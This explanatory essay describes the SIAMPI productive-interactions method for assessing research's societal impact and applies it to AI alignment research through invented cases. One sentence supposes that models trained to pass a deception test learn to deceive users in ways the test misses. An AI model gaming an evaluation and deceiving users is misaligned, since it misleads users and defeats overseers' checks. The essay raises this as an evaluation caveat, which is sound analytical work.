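# The productive interactions approach to the societal impact of research, and its use for AI alignment research

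## Why the societal impact of research is hard to trace, and what SIAMPI proposed

The productive interactions approach is a way to assess what research does for the world outside science. Evaluators document the exchanges between a research group and its stakeholders, the people and organisations outside the group that use its research, fund it or feel its effects. An exchange is productive when it leads stakeholders to try to use the research. The European Union project SIAMPI (short for "social impact assessment methods" and "productive interactions") developed the approach between 2009 and 2011, and Spaapen and van Drooge presented it to other evaluators in *Introducing ‘productive interactions’ in social impact assessment* (2011).

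Societal impact here means a change in what stakeholders do that the research helped to bring about, such as a hospital adopting a new guideline or a ministry rewriting a rule. SIAMPI's own papers call this "social impact". Funders and governments want evidence of such changes. According to Spaapen and van Drooge, this evidence is hard to get mainly because the effects often appear long after the research, and they have more than one cause.

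### The delay

The most quoted estimate of the delay is that medical research takes 17 years to reach practice, but the evidence for it is weaker than its popularity suggests. *How long does biomedical research take?* (Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues, 2015) points out that three studies arrived at 17 years while measuring different, though overlapping, parts of the process. *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?* (Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti, 2025) re-examines the usual source, a 2000 paper by Balas and Boren. That paper reported an average of 17 years across earlier studies, which varied by specialty and by what each study meant by "practice". Balas and Boren also made their own estimate for nine clinical disciplines. Use of a landmark finding grew by about 3.2 percentage points a year, so it would take 15.6 years to reach 50%: 6.3 years for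 the finding to get into reviews, papers and textbooks, and another 9.3 for it to get into practice.

Other estimates vary. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011), in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question*, reviewed 23 papers that estimated the delay in health research and found few of the estimates comparable. For cancer research, *Evaluating cancer research impact* (2021) reports an estimate of 15 years, with seven from funding to publication and eight from publication to a change in clinical practice. In information and communication technology (ICT), SIAMPI's *Final report on social impacts of research* (Barker, Cox and colleagues, 2011) found that delays of 5 to 10 years were not unusual. In 2020, *From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* examined what it would take to reduce the lag to 17 months. Regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccines in less time than that, but those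 vaccines also drew on decades of earlier work, so the length of the lag depends on the starting point chosen.

Whatever the true delay in a given field, it makes research hard to evaluate on the usual schedule. Dutch evaluations generally cover the previous six years, according to ERiC's *Evaluating the societal relevance of academic research* (2010), a guide for the institutions being evaluated. A group whose work takes 15 years to reach practice will have almost no impact to show in that period. An evaluator who waits the full 15 years can credit the work, but by then the researchers may have moved on, and it is too late to inform funding decisions.

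### Attribution and contribution

Waiting also makes the second problem worse, because more causes affect the outcome over time. Kok and Schuit (2012), in *Contribution mapping*, give the example of Edward Jenner, who studied cowpox vaccination at the end of the eighteenth century. His study may be linked in some way to the global eradication of smallpox in 1977. Kok and Schuit call it an error to *attribute* eradication to the study, which means naming the study as the cause. Nobody can trace the link, and too many other people were involved, from vaccine makers to the health workers who ran the campaigns. Saying that the study *contributed* means claiming that it was one of several causes and explaining how it helped. For example, Jenner's work gave later vaccinators evidence that a mild infection could protect against a deadly one.

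Strictly attributing a change to research requires a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the research. For historical cases such as Jenner's work on vaccination, no one can observe that alternative. *Evaluating the impact of field epidemiology training programs* (2025) notes that even for a present-day programme, the estimate takes time, money and specialist skill. The same review describes a less demanding alternative, contribution analysis, which aims to reduce uncertainty about whether a programme contributed to a change rather than to prove its effect.

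A claim that research contributed to an outcome is easier to support, but it is also less informative. An evaluator can show that two pieces of research both contributed to a new hospital guideline without knowing which mattered more. The counterfactual question also remains, because a sceptic can fairly ask whether someone else would have published the same result a year later.

Evaluators can occasionally attribute a social change to research. Barker and colleagues describe a British social science centre, BRASS, whose researchers developed social marketing techniques, which use advertising methods for public purposes. Fire services in Wales applied the techniques and grass fires fell. Barker and colleagues consider the fall attributable to the research, though they give no figures for it. Few cases are as easy to evaluate, because one user applied one technique to one problem. Another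 BRASS project brought together communities with opposing interests in Argentine mining for unprecedented talks. The talks were clearly a result of the project, but at the time of the SIAMPI study it was too early to say whether any mine would change its practices. Barker and colleagues conclude that research almost never produces a social change alone.

Users cannot always help either. In one SIAMPI case, a stakeholder had clearly changed its behaviour but did not know that research was behind the change until the interviewers raised it. This is a reason to interview users, since no document would have revealed the link. It also calls for some caution, because users may agree too easily when an interviewer suggests an influence.

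### Why citation counts do not settle the matter

Citation counts are cheap to collect and start to accumulate within a few years, but they only record use by other researchers who are writing papers. If a fire officer uses research to redesign a safety campaign, that use produces no citation. De Jong (2015) argues in *Engaging scientists* that measures of scholarly output can at most hint at potential societal impact, because the links between the two are usually indirect and slow.

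In *Societal output and use of research performed by health research groups*, Mostert, Ellenbroek and colleagues (2010) tested whether scientific and societal performance were connected at Leiden University Medical Center in the Netherlands. They asked its 43 departments to list everything they did that seemed relevant to society, and 19 replied. The lists included television appearances, patents and treatment protocols. They sorted the entries into 23 indicators and combined these into a societal score for each department, which correlated weakly with a scientific score based on publications and citations.

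This evidence is modest because it comes from a single institution where fewer than half the departments took part, and the investigators chose the weights themselves. The societal score also covered only communication, uptake and outside income. It excluded improvements in health on the grounds that they take decades and can't be credited to a single group. The study suggests that evaluators who care about contact with people outside science should look for it separately, rather than assume that a well-cited department has much of it, but it doesn't show that citations are unrelated to impact.

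### From Sci_Quest to SIAMPI

In the mid-1980s the Dutch government introduced a funding system that allowed assessment committees to weigh the social and economic relevance of university research. It didn't tell them how, and most committees ignored the criterion. A new national protocol in 1994 kept the criterion but again gave no instructions. *Evaluating Research in Context* (Spaapen, Dijstelbloem and Wamelink, 2007) recounts this history as background to its own method.

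They belonged to Sci_Quest, an independent network of Dutch researchers and science policymakers that built the method in two studies between 1998 and 2002. The Consultative Committee of Sector Councils, an intermediary between research institutions and the users of research, commissioned both. The studies covered about thirty research programmes, twelve in agricultural sciences at Wageningen and the rest in pharmacy at Utrecht and Groningen.

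The method had four steps. First, the evaluators established what a group took its mission to be. Second, they measured its output and its dealings with each of the domains it worked for, such as science, industry and policy, and plotted the results on a single chart. Third, they asked stakeholders about the effects of the work. Finally, they compared these findings with the group's own account of its mission and discussed strategy with the group. In the pharmacy study, the chart had 15 benchmarks on a five-point scale, according to *Research impact*, a review of assessment methods by Greenhalgh, Raftery and colleagues (2016). The evaluators used the scores to inform the discussion of what the group should do next.

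In 2006 the main Dutch science policy organisations took up the work in a joint project called Evaluating Research in Context (ERiC). The dates in Spaapen and colleagues' book show that Sci_Quest came before ERiC, although Greenhalgh and colleagues describe it as a product of ERiC. The ERiC partners included the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, the research council NWO, the associations of both kinds of Dutch university and the Rathenau Institute. They ran pilot studies in architecture, law, electrical engineering and mechanical engineering, and in 2010 published the guide, which supplements the national evaluation protocols.

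The guide deals with the delay by widening the definition of relevance. Research counts as relevant if it has already contributed to society, or if there is a well-founded expectation that it will. According to ERiC, where researchers have exchanges with stakeholders, there is "more reason to expect" an impact sooner or later.

SIAMPI, which the organisations behind ERiC coordinated, took the idea abroad. It ran from March 2009 to March 2011 under EU grant 230330. Jack Spaapen of the Royal Netherlands Academy led it, and the other partners were the Rathenau Institute, the Manchester Institute of Innovation Research, the Spanish institute INGENIO and the Fondation Maison des Sciences de l'Homme in France. The project had three objectives:

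- to identify productive interactions in four fields of research;
- to understand better whether research needs such interactions in order to have an impact;
- to develop evaluation tools that would work across fields and that institutions could keep using.

The four fields were nanotechnology (with cases in France and the Netherlands), ICT (in Britain, the Netherlands and at EU level), health (in the Netherlands), and the social sciences and humanities (in Britain and Spain). CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, records that they had "various grades of social impact". In nanotechnology, for example, the team expected to find researchers and users gathering around particular applications but rarely did, because the research was still so far from any product.

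### The bet on interactions

SIAMPI's main proposal was that evaluators should study what passes between researchers and users, and spend less effort on the eventual effects. Research has to reach people before it can change what they do, whether through personal contact, through a text or object, or along with money. Much of this contact takes place during the research or soon afterwards, so evaluators can observe it without waiting 15 years. Where an effect has already appeared, evaluators can trace it back to the research group by asking the people who had contact with the research what they took from it. This helps when an effect has many causes, although it can only support a claim that the research contributed.

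The approach relies heavily on the assumption that contact now makes impact later more likely. De Jong says only that the type and intensity of interactions "may be a reliable predictor" of societal outcomes in the long run. He also concedes that process indicators, which measure what researchers do on the way to impact, had received little study. According to its CORDIS record, SIAMPI originally aimed to show that interactions are a necessary condition for impact. The project fell somewhat short of this aim, since Barker and colleagues reported cases in which researchers acted without any response from a stakeholder and an impact still followed. They also found that arranging the conditions for interaction does not guarantee results.

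The other part of the bet concerned the purpose of evaluation. Spaapen and van Drooge put learning first, ahead of judging. Kok and Schuit observe that even a complete trail back from 1977 would not have shown Jenner what to do differently to get his results used. A group that records whom it talked to, what those people wanted and what they did afterwards might learn this while there is still time to act on it.

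The approach is poorly suited to ranking research. Greenhalgh and colleagues judged both Sci_Quest and SIAMPI to be complex and expensive to carry out, with no easy way to compare projects, and found little uptake in health research beyond the original work.

### Alignment research

Alignment research is research on making AI systems pursue the aims that their developers and users intend. Researchers experiment with training methods, test models for deceptive behaviour, study what happens inside models, and develop mathematical theory about systems that nobody has built yet. AI laboratories, the companies that develop the most capable models, do a large part of this research. They include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Other researchers work at universities, non-profits such as Redwood Research, and government institutes such as the UK's AI Security Institute. The laboratories are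 also the most obvious users of the results, since they train the models. Regulators, independent testers, businesses that build products on the models, and other researchers may also use the results.

Anyone who asks in retrospect which alignment agendas were worth pursuing faces both of the problems SIAMPI described. The delay before research has an effect may be short for a training method, which a laboratory could adopt within months, but very long for theory about future systems. In the meantime, an evaluator who looks only at effects cannot tell a slow agenda from a useless one. The causes are also hard to separate. If a laboratory starts to monitor its models in a new way, the idea might go back to a combination of a university paper, a non-profit's experiments, the laboratory's own unpublished failures and a conversation at a workshop. A competitor might also have been about to try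 the same thing.

Citation counts would help little in tracing the societal impact of an alignment paper, because they mainly reflect the opinion of other researchers. De Jong groups artificial intelligence with engineering and biomedical science, fields in which researchers serve many different audiences but their peers mostly set the standards. If an engineer at a laboratory read the paper and changed a training run because of it, the evidence is probably in an internal document or the engineer's memory, and an evaluator would have to ask for it.

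## When an interaction counts as productive

Evaluators who study interactions instead of waiting for effects need a way to tell which interactions were useful. In SIAMPI, an interaction is productive when it leads a stakeholder to make an effort to use the research. Suppose a hospital manager hears a talk about research on preventing falls. At this point there has only been contact. If she then asks the staff of one ward to test the advice, she has made an effort to use the research, and the interaction becomes productive. If the hospital goes on to change how its nurses look after frail patients, that change in behaviour is a societal impact of the research.

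Molas-Gallart, Rafols and Tang (2014) set out this chain most clearly in *On the relationship between interdisciplinarity and impact*, a study of fifteen investments in British social science. They count an interaction as productive once contact leads a stakeholder to make an effort to engage with the research or its results. It becomes an impact once stakeholders do things differently or do new things. They mention only direct contact here, but under SIAMPI's approach a paper or a piece of software can also start the chain.

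Many people who read a paper do nothing with it, so not every interaction is productive. Belcher, Davel and Claus (2020) point out in *A refined method for theory-based evaluation of the societal impacts of research* that some productive interactions never lead to an impact. The test on the ward might fail, or the hospital might have no money to extend it.

### Direct, indirect and financial interactions

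SIAMPI sorted interactions into three kinds:

- **Direct interactions** are personal contacts, whether face to face or by telephone, video or e-mail.
- **Indirect interactions** are contacts through a text or an object, such as a report, an exhibition, a model or a film.
- **Financial interactions** are exchanges of money or support in kind, such as a research contract or a contribution to a research programme. Barker and colleagues also include intellectual property rights and any correspondence about a contract.

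The SIAMPI project first divided interactions into four kinds, which its CORDIS record lists as people, texts, artefacts and support. The ERiC guide divides them in much the same way. SIAMPI later merged texts and artefacts into one kind.

Evaluators don't always classify the same kind of contact in the same way. Barker and colleagues treat e-mail as direct contact, but De Jong lists it as indirect in a case where computer scientists helped a university hospital to adapt their software for analysing brain images. That collaboration involved over 700 e-mails, so the classification of e-mail could determine which of two projects appears to have had more direct contact.

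SIAMPI set financial interactions apart because exchanging knowledge is not their main purpose. According to Barker and colleagues, they result from earlier interactions between the stakeholder and the researcher. A company that commissions a study has usually already read the group's work or met its members, so the payment is mainly a sign that the earlier contact mattered to the company. ERiC similarly lists willingness to fund research as evidence of stakeholders' interest.

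Sometimes, though, funding leads to the interactions. One SIAMPI case was the department of public health and general practice at Leiden University Medical Center. It planned its research on care for the elderly together with doctors, nursing homes and health authorities because ZonMw, the main Dutch funder of health research, required such contact.

The three kinds also overlap, because "direct" and "indirect" describe how a contact takes place, while "financial" describes what is exchanged. Barker and colleagues give the example of an academic who works as a paid consultant to a government office. She interacts with the office in all three ways at once, financially through her fee, indirectly through the reports that officials read, and directly through her meetings with them.

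If officials fund a researcher, meet with her and read her report, an evaluator who counts each of these as a productive interaction makes one relationship look like three. It's also hard to apply the effort test to each one separately, because officials who try out one of her recommendations may have found it in the report, understood it in the meeting and taken it seriously because they had paid for it. It makes more sense to record one relationship, list the three forms it took, and note the effort once. The list is still useful because Barker and colleagues concluded from their health cases that combining several kinds of interaction makes an impact more likely.

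### How the published definitions differ

Spaapen and van Drooge begin with exchanges that produce knowledge which is "both scientifically robust and socially relevant" and which the participants value. They then add the effort test, which requires stakeholders to try to "somehow use or apply" what they took from the exchange, whether that is a research result, practical information or someone's experience. Research Impact Canada's *Productive Interactions* (2012), a discussion of the paper for people who connect researchers with users, quotes this test. A stakeholder who acts on a practical tip from a conversation with a researcher passes it.

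People who repeat the definition can easily leave out the effort test. De Jong, Balaban and Nedeva (2022), in *From ‘productive interactions’ to ‘enabling conditions’*, quote only the part about robust and relevant knowledge. They report that over 200 publications have built on the concept's three founding papers, so it matters which version those publications adopted. Without the effort test, a workshop can count as productive because it generated good ideas that everyone present valued, even if nobody tried to use them afterwards.

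Barker and colleagues define a productive interaction in two ways in SIAMPI's final report. When describing the original approach, they call an interaction productive if it leads towards a change of behaviour by researchers or stakeholders. Researchers might change their agenda, for example, but only a change by stakeholders counts as social impact. When describing the case studies, they call an interaction productive if stakeholders make efforts to apply research results to social goals. They add that this means "we have to see a change in behaviour".

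If an interaction must change a stakeholder's behaviour to be productive, and that same change also counts as the impact, then a productive interaction is no longer a separate step between research and impact. A hospital that tests some advice on one ward and then drops it has either had no productive interaction or has already experienced an impact, and neither describes the case well.

De Jong and several members of the SIAMPI team offered a third version in a 2014 article, which became a chapter of his thesis. They define productive interactions as encounters in which researchers and stakeholders develop and use knowledge that is academically sound and socially valuable. They keep only the direct and indirect kinds, and treat money as a resource that an interaction may involve, like an intellectual property agreement or the use of equipment. This avoids the problem with the consultant,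 because her fee becomes a feature of her meetings and reports. However, the article is inconsistent, and later describes investments in a software project as "financial interactions".

The article also has a broader definition of impact, which includes changes in stakeholders' attitudes and opinions as well as in their behaviour. An evaluator who follows it could count a stakeholder's change of mind as an impact even if their behaviour stayed the same.

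### Four invented alignment cases

Suppose a university group publishes a method for detecting when an AI model is deceiving its users. The table shows how the two main tests would classify four things that might happen next.

| What happens | Productive if a stakeholder must make an effort (Spaapen and van Drooge)? | Productive if behaviour must change on either side (Barker and colleagues)? | Societal impact? |
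|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory employee reads the paper | No | No | No, unless a changed opinion is enough |
| The employee tries the method | Yes | Only if a trial counts as changed behaviour | Not yet, if the laboratory is the stakeholder |
| The laboratory changes its training procedure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The outside group changes its agenda at a laboratory's request | Not by itself | Yes | No |

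A laboratory employee who only reads the group's paper has had an indirect interaction with the group, but has not tried to use its work. Molas-Gallart and colleagues use looser wording, under which an afternoon spent working through the paper could count as an effort to engage with the research. It's better to require an attempt at use. If reading were enough, every group with a reader at a laboratory could claim a productive interaction, and the term would do little to distinguish between groups.

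Suppose the employee spends a week running the method on one of the laboratory's models, gets poor results and gives up. The interaction was still productive, because the effort test doesn't require success. Whether it had an impact depends on whose behaviour the evaluator looks at. The employee did something new, and Barker and colleagues accept changes by individuals as well as organisations. But the laboratory goes on training and releasing models as before, and for most purposes its behaviour is what matters. It is therefore sensible to conclude that the interaction was productive but has had no impact yet.

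Changing the training procedure passes every test, provided that the evaluator can show that the paper helped to bring the change about. But the research may not have done any good. Belcher and colleagues point out that SIAMPI has no counterfactual and doesn't assess the value of an impact. The laboratory might have made the same change anyway. SIAMPI would also record an impact if the laboratory trained its models to pass the group's test and they learned to deceive users in ways that the test misses.

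**Changing the agenda.** Suppose the laboratory asks the group to study deception in longer tasks, and the group agrees. The choice of definition matters most in this case. If a change on either side is enough, the interaction is productive, and ERiC likewise lists stakeholders' input into the research agenda as a type of productive interaction. Under the effort test, the request isn't enough unless the laboratory also tries to use the group's work. The laboratory may already have tried the method and made the request because it failed on long tasks, which an evaluator could find out by asking.

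A changed research agenda is ambiguous evidence of success. The laboratory may have pointed the group to a more useful question, or it may have drawn the group away from questions the laboratory would rather avoid. Barker and colleagues warn that both ministries and private funders can dominate how research agendas are set. An AI laboratory that controls access to its models could have similar power over a small outside group. Evaluators should record changes in agenda, but separately from attempts to use the research.

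All four cases assume that the laboratory employee is a stakeholder, although laboratories also do alignment research themselves. De Jong counts researchers from other fields as stakeholders if they take up the knowledge and develop it further. Barker and colleagues note that in fields such as architecture, law and medicine, the same people are sometimes researchers and sometimes practitioners. The employee's use of the paper is therefore a better guide to their role than their job title. Citing it in another paper is academic use, while running its method on the laboratory's models is stakeholder use. People can also switch roles by changing employers.

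### The blurred line between interaction and impact

Barker and colleagues admit that the distinction between impact and interaction "might become fuzzy", especially when there are many stakeholders whose roles and expectations shift along the way. Spaapen and van Drooge don't draw a clear line either, because the transition between the two "is often gradual" (quoted in Smit and Hessels, 2021, *The production of scientific and societal value in research evaluation*). For example, a one-week trial at a laboratory might turn into an occasional check, then a check before every release, and finally a written rule, and there may be no particular day on which the laboratory's behaviour changed.

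One of de Jong's cases shows how this affects a verdict. Dutch computer scientists demonstrated that formal logic could represent a medical protocol for treating breast cancer, and found that existing treatment recommendations were inconsistent. An institute responsible for the quality of health care realised that it should improve its internal procedures. Doctors did not take up the method, because it didn't fit their routines and few people had the necessary skills. De Jong classes the case as an outcome with potential impact, but his definition of impact includes changed attitudes and opinions, so the institute's realisation was arguably already an impact.

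Research can also matter when it supports what people already do. In their health cases, Barker and colleagues found "confirmative impacts", for example from reports on workforce planning that largely supported existing policy on how many people to train. A ministry that reads such a report and keeps its policy has used the research, but a test that requires changed behaviour would not count this use. Nor would it count a laboratory that considered dropping a safety check but kept it after reading a study showing that the check worked.

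Evaluators disagree about how much the blurring matters. Burghardt (2022), in *Productive interactions/SIAMPI*, describes how a team at Erasmus University Rotterdam used the approach on an education project, and criticises the approach for leaving unclear where productive interactions stop and impact begins. Smit and Hessels are more sympathetic to blurred boundaries. They think research and its use develop within the same networks of people, so sharply dividing scientific from societal value would misrepresent how research works. But they accept that evaluators have practical reasons to treat societal value separately.

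The damage is small if the purpose of the evaluation is to learn. A group can improve its method if it finds out why a laboratory gave up on it after a week, whatever an evaluator calls the trial. The damage is much greater if someone wants to compare groups by counting their impacts, because one evaluator may count something as an impact that another counts as an interaction, and every group has a reason to prefer the more generous label.

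The blurring is most harmful to SIAMPI's central claim that productive interactions help bring about impact. Research Impact Canada asks whether the idea is "a bit circular", since productive interactions look much like the collaborations that people already knew were helpful. If "productive" means that a stakeholder's behaviour changed, the claim is true by definition and no case study could count against it. The effort test avoids this problem because people often abandon what they try, so case studies could show whether or not efforts tend to lead to lasting changes.

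Evaluators can limit the problem by recording the contact, the effort and the change separately. Burghardt's colleagues did part of this when they coded their interviews for both interactions and changes in attitudes, knowledge, relationships, networks and skills. For the invented detection method, a record might state that an employee read the paper in March, tested the method on one model in May, and made it part of every training run from September. The people involved could confirm or correct each entry, and readers who disagreed about where impact begins could apply their own definition to the same record.

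## How an assessment is carried out

Anyone who wants to record contact, effort and change separately has to get the information from somewhere, and much of it exists only in people's memories. SIAMPI's procedure therefore relies heavily on interviews. Barker and colleagues set it out in three steps:

1. Identify the main channels of interaction, whether direct, indirect or financial.
2. Establish the main instances of societal impact by interviewing researchers and stakeholders.
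3. Find evidence that connects the channels to the impacts.

For a group that studies falls in hospitals, the first step might produce a list with a yearly meeting for nurses, a handbook and a contract with a health insurer. The second might show that one ward now reviews the medication of every patient who has fallen. In the third, the evaluator finds out whether the ward got the idea from the meeting, the handbook or somewhere else.

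For the third step, the SIAMPI team worked backwards, starting from a change and tracing it through interactions to the researchers. This stops an evaluator from treating every contact as a success. However, it also leaves out the contacts that led to nothing, so the evaluator can't work out how often contact leads to anything.

The three steps don't specify how much evidence is needed to connect a channel to an impact. The team used whatever interviews and documents they could get, and the strength of the connection varied widely between cases.

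### Interviewing both sides

De Jong and his co-authors give the fullest account of the interviews in describing the ICT cases. They used one interview protocol for researchers and another for stakeholders. They asked researchers about their background, the potential users of their work, how they interacted with those users, and what came of it. They asked stakeholders about their background, their organisation's use of academic knowledge in general, how they dealt with the researchers and with their own stakeholders, and what had changed in their organisation as a result.

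The questions about academic knowledge in general show what other research the organisation draws on. An evaluator who asks only about one group's work may overestimate that work's importance. The questions about the stakeholder's own stakeholders follow the research one step further. For example, a company that had built forensic software on university research described visiting police departments to present its product. The university researchers might have known little about those visits.

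Each interview lasted one to two hours and was semi-structured, meaning the interviewers had a list of topics but could follow up on unexpected answers. They recorded and transcribed the conversations, then colour-coded passages by type of interaction and impact. A second interviewer checked the transcripts and the coding. The team also read websites, annual reports, policy documents and earlier evaluations for context. Finally, the interviewees read the descriptions of their projects and corrected factual mistakes, and the team discussed its overall analysis of the Dutch department with its head.

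De Jong reports that the researchers' and stakeholders' accounts were consistent. This is encouraging, but the team chose its four examples partly because it could reconstruct them in enough detail, which would tend to exclude projects where memories had faded or the two sides disagreed. Letting people check the descriptions corrects errors such as wrong dates, but not exaggerations that flatter everyone involved.

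De Jong and his co-authors answer the criticism that an assessment takes too much labour by arguing that two questions can guide the data collection. The first is whom the researchers interact with, and how, both during the research and afterwards when they try to get it used. The second is what the researchers have contributed to those people's opinions and activities. These questions keep an interview focused, and a group preparing its own evaluation could answer them in an afternoon. But both are questions for the researchers. They can answer the first from their diaries, but the second is about what happened inside someone else's organisation, so an evaluator still needs to ask the stakeholders.

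### The Dutch health case

The health case shows how much work a larger assessment takes. One of its two subjects was NIVEL, the Netherlands Institute for Health Services Research, an independent non-profit that depends largely on outside funding for its projects. The SIAMPI team interviewed all 15 of its programme coordinators and managers. They then examined a sample of 21 projects and interviewed 20 stakeholders named in connection with them.

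The team did 35 interviews in total. If these took as long as the ICT interviews, the team had 35 to 70 hours of conversation to analyse. There was slightly less than one stakeholder interview per project, so the team could not compare different users' accounts of a typical project.

NIVEL was also easy to study this way. Its purpose is to inform health policy and practice, and it holds formal consultation rounds and organises user groups for its projects, so its staff know who their stakeholders are.

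The other subject was Leiden University Medical Center, which had about 6,500 employees and from which the team selected three departments. The team interviewed six stakeholders for the department of public health and general practice, but none for gynaecology or anatomy, because it lacked the information it needed about their stakeholders. Researchers in those two departments also struggled to see how the questions related to the study's purpose. Barker and colleagues suspect that the centre's earlier attempts to devise indicators of societal relevance had led these researchers to expect something different.

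The anatomy department's work added to the difficulty because it was basic research on stem cells, and the department expected clinical uses only in the long run. Its researchers hesitated to approach patient groups or the public, partly because the subject was politically sensitive. The gynaecologists' only contact with stakeholders was through student exchanges and information for patients.

The evaluators had heard only one side, so they could not tell whether these two departments had any impact. Evaluators should record such a result as unknown rather than as no impact, particularly if someone will later compare the departments.

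Where the team did reach stakeholders, it mostly found small adjustments to policies and professional practice. One clearer case was a political decision to postpone a local health centre for the elderly after research indicated that such centres lead to unwarranted increases in health care. The team also found that personal contact was most common during agenda-setting and research, while reports and publications became more important afterwards. The boards of both institutions decided to use the approach in their next evaluations, which suggests that they found it worth the effort.

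### Grades of evidence

The Centre for Business Relationships, Accountability, Sustainability and Society (BRASS), a social science centre at Cardiff University, provides a better test of the third step, because its projects ranged from one with a measured effect to others with no visible effect yet. The study used two structured questionnaires, one for researchers and one for stakeholders. Greenhalgh and colleagues report that it found few if any linear paths from research to impact. Many of the collaborations helped to develop new business models that had not yet had an identifiable impact. In *Tracing ‘productive interactions’ to identify social impacts*, Molas-Gallart and Tang (2011) call the impacts found in their interviews "perceived", which is accurate because the evidence is mainly what people say.

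The grass fire project with the Welsh fire services had much stronger evidence. A consultant who had worked with the BRASS researchers introduced them to the fire service in South Wales, where people deliberately started about 3,600 grass fires a year between 2003 and 2009. *Unintended consequences in demarketing anti-social behaviour* (Peattie, Peattie and Newcombe, 2016) describes the campaign that followed. Ken Peattie, listed first on the paper, directed BRASS, according to Cardiff University's *Our Legacy*.

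The academics and the fire service spent a year finding out who set the fires and why. They learned that many were teenagers, who set fires partly out of boredom and partly because it had become a local tradition over three generations. At Easter 2010 the fire service ran 16 days of activities for young people in the town of Tonypandy. It also patrolled the areas where fires were common, worked with the police on the first arrests for starting grass fires, and encouraged shops not to sell disposable lighters to young people. The nearby town of Aberdare, which usually had similar weather and about as many fires, served as a comparison.

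| Period in 2010 | Fires in Tonypandy | Fires in Aberdare |
|---|---|---|
| Fortnight before the Easter holiday | 28 | 21 |
| Easter holiday, with activities in Tonypandy | 11 | 19 |
| Fortnight after the holiday | 25 | 84 |
| All six weeks | 64 | 124 |

Over the preceding six years, Tonypandy had 523 fires and Aberdare had 552, a ratio of 0.947. In the six weeks of 2010, Tonypandy had 64 and Aberdare had 124, a ratio of 0.516. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives 0.545, so Tonypandy had about 46% fewer fires than expected from its past record and the number of fires in Aberdare. The 95% confidence interval for this reduction is 25% to 61%. By the same kind of comparison, fires in Tonypandy were on average 37% lower over the following six months.

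Dry weather would have increased fires in both towns, so Aberdare gives a rough idea of what would have happened in Tonypandy without the campaign. It is therefore reasonable to attribute the effect to the campaign. SIAMPI's interviews could not have produced this estimate, which relied on the fire service's incident log and a decision, made before the campaign began, to compare the two towns.

The evidence still has weaknesses. Much of the difference arose in the fortnight after the holiday, when Aberdare had 84 fires, and anything that encouraged fire-setting in Aberdare alone would make the campaign look more effective than it was. The comparison also tests the whole campaign, including the patrols and arrests, so it can't isolate the effect of the marketing techniques. The academics helped to design, run and evaluate the campaign, although the fire service supplied the counts.

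**The mining talks.** The Argentine project had no comparison group. Shared friends and relatives first put the researchers in touch with the people involved, and Barker and colleagues attribute the talks that followed to the project. The researchers helped bring the opposing communities together, and such talks had never taken place before, so it seems unlikely that they would have happened then without the project. The final impact was still unknown. To find out whether the talks improved mining practices or relations between the communities, an evaluator would have had to return some years later.

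The evidence is weaker still where research is one of many influences and nobody can isolate its effect. In one of SIAMPI's Spanish cases, researchers rediscovered and published sixteenth-century music. Few people listen to it, so audience figures would make the work look almost worthless. The SIAMPI team suggested looking instead at how it combines with other efforts to recover and understand Spain's cultural past. This account of the research's contribution is plausible, but it depends on judgement much more than the grass-fire estimate does.

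### When the chain is too long

The team chose nanoscience partly because people expected so much from it. They studied research groups in Paris, Orsay, Mulhouse, Twente and Eindhoven, whose subjects ranged from machines made of a single molecule to components for computer chips. Most of the groups were so far from any finished product that the team could not connect their interactions to effects on end users.

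One research group, for example, worked with a company to build demonstrators, or working prototypes, of circuits that convert analogue signals into digital ones. The company scaled up the design and sold the circuits as components to its own customers, with whom the research group rarely dealt. An evaluator could ask the company whether it had used the prototype, but to find out what the circuits did for anyone else, they would have to interview the customers, and possibly the customers' customers. Each would know about its own supplier but little about the laboratory where the design began. Barker and colleagues add that a single link often connects one part of such a chain to the next, so an evaluator may be unable to trace the chain further if one person has left or won't talk.

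Groups doing more basic work were even further from societal impact, since their main users were other nanoscience groups. The team therefore looked for uptake by industry and found some examples. This is a sensible fallback as long as the evaluator states it openly, because a company's decision to manufacture a component is weak evidence that the component benefits society.

Health researchers make a similar compromise when they use "intermediary endpoints", nearer goals that indicate a later effect. For example, a test that detects a cancer early may be available within a few years, long before anyone can observe fewer deaths. The compromise works well here because doctors have good reason to think early detection saves lives. It is harder to justify for theoretical alignment research on AI systems that nobody has built. An evaluator could document that other theorists had used a result,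 but would have much less reason to believe the result would eventually make a system safer.

### What the evaluators produce

A SIAMPI assessment usually ends in a written account of each case, with a table and often a diagram, but no overall score. For each ICT project, de Jong and his co-authors wrote a short history. Their table listed the impact, the direct and indirect stakeholders, the interactions, the resources and the time between the research and its effect. A network diagram showed which organisations had dealt with one another.

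*Nudging in het Onderwijs* (Nguyen, van Eck and Smit, 2021), by a team at Erasmus University Rotterdam, assessed a project that was still under way, in which teachers at Dutch vocational colleges designed and tested nudges, small changes meant to steer students' behaviour. The team chose SIAMPI because it can be applied to unfinished research and might help the project improve. Between February and June 2021 they selected interviewees with the project's academic lead, held eight online interviews, and coded the transcripts using a scheme they had drawn up in advance.

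Their report is about twenty pages long. It opens with a teacher counting raised hands after her new video-call background invited students to ask questions. It then describes the direct, indirect and financial interactions, summarises them in a table, and maps the stakeholders.

The detail under each heading varies in quality. One teacher recalled attending four meetings, giving an interview and receiving a classroom visit, all of which someone else could check. A participant said they had started using nudging in other projects, which is good evidence of an effort to use the research. Nguyen and colleagues also count "positive discourse" about nudging as an indirect interaction, but enthusiasm is neither a text nor an object, and people can speak warmly of an idea they never use.

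The summary describes the nudges as the most tangible outcome, whatever their eventual effect on students' results. Readers therefore learn that the collaboration worked well, but not whether it helped the students. This was partly unavoidable, because the project was due to run until 2022.

The amount of work depends mostly on the number of cases and how easily the evaluators can find stakeholders. Eight interviews of an hour or two would take at most 16 hours, yet the Erasmus assessment took about five months. The interviews are a small part of the work, since someone must also choose the interviewees, code the transcripts, write the account and discuss it with the people it describes.

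### Where assessments break down

**Missing records.** Researchers generally keep track of the outputs they have to account for, mainly publications. The SIAMPI team found all three kinds of interaction in every field, but few other records were kept, so it lacked the data to compare channels within each kind, such as meetings and telephone calls. Long and friendly relationships can leave the fewest records. At the Spanish research council, many researchers had known the same stakeholders for more than 20 years and often worked with them without a contract.

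One remedy is to keep records during the work. The Wales Centre for Public Policy has attached a researcher to three of its live projects to test methods including stakeholder surveys and "reflective impact logs", according to WCPP's *Embedded impact researcher*. Entries written during a project should be more reliable than memories several years later, though staff have to find time to write them.

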